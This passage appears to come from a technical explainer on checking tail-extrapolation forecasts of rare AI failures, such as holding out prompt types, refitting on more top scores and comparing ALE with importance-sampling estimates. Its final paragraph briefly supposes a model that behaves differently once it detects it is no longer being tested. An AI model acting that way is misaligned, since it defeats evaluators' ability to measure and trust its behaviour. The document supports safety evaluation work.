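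Random splits put the same types of prompt in both parts, so the evaluator should also hold out whole types, such as a language, an attack style or a group of users. If forecasts from the remaining types are far too low for the held-out type, the tail depends on which types are in the test. Reading the ten highest-scoring queries can reveal the same problem. If eight of them use one attack style, the line mainly describes that style, and a separate forecast for each style would be more informative.

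Another check is to fit the line to the highest 20 or 50 scores instead of the highest ten. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the extra points to improve the forecast when the tail is nearly straight but to make it worse when the tail is curved or a mixture. A forecast that keeps changing as the evaluator adds points may therefore be unreliable.

For extrapolation between models, the evaluator can compare the failures found along the path with known failures of the original model. The evaluator can also compare ALE's main estimate with the importance-sampling estimate it produces from the same labelled batch. For the later encryption model, the two estimates differed by a factor of 100, so an evaluator would have noticed a problem. But at step 9 of the file-conversion task they differed by only a factor of three, and both were far too low. Agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they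 are accurate, because both depend on the same sampled failures.

These checks can't reveal a type of prompt that is missing from all the data, or a model that behaves differently once it detects that it's no longer being tested. By the rule of three, a type of prompt that never appears among 100,000 random queries could still make up 30,000 of every billion queries, and the model might fail on all of them, however low the extrapolated rate was.
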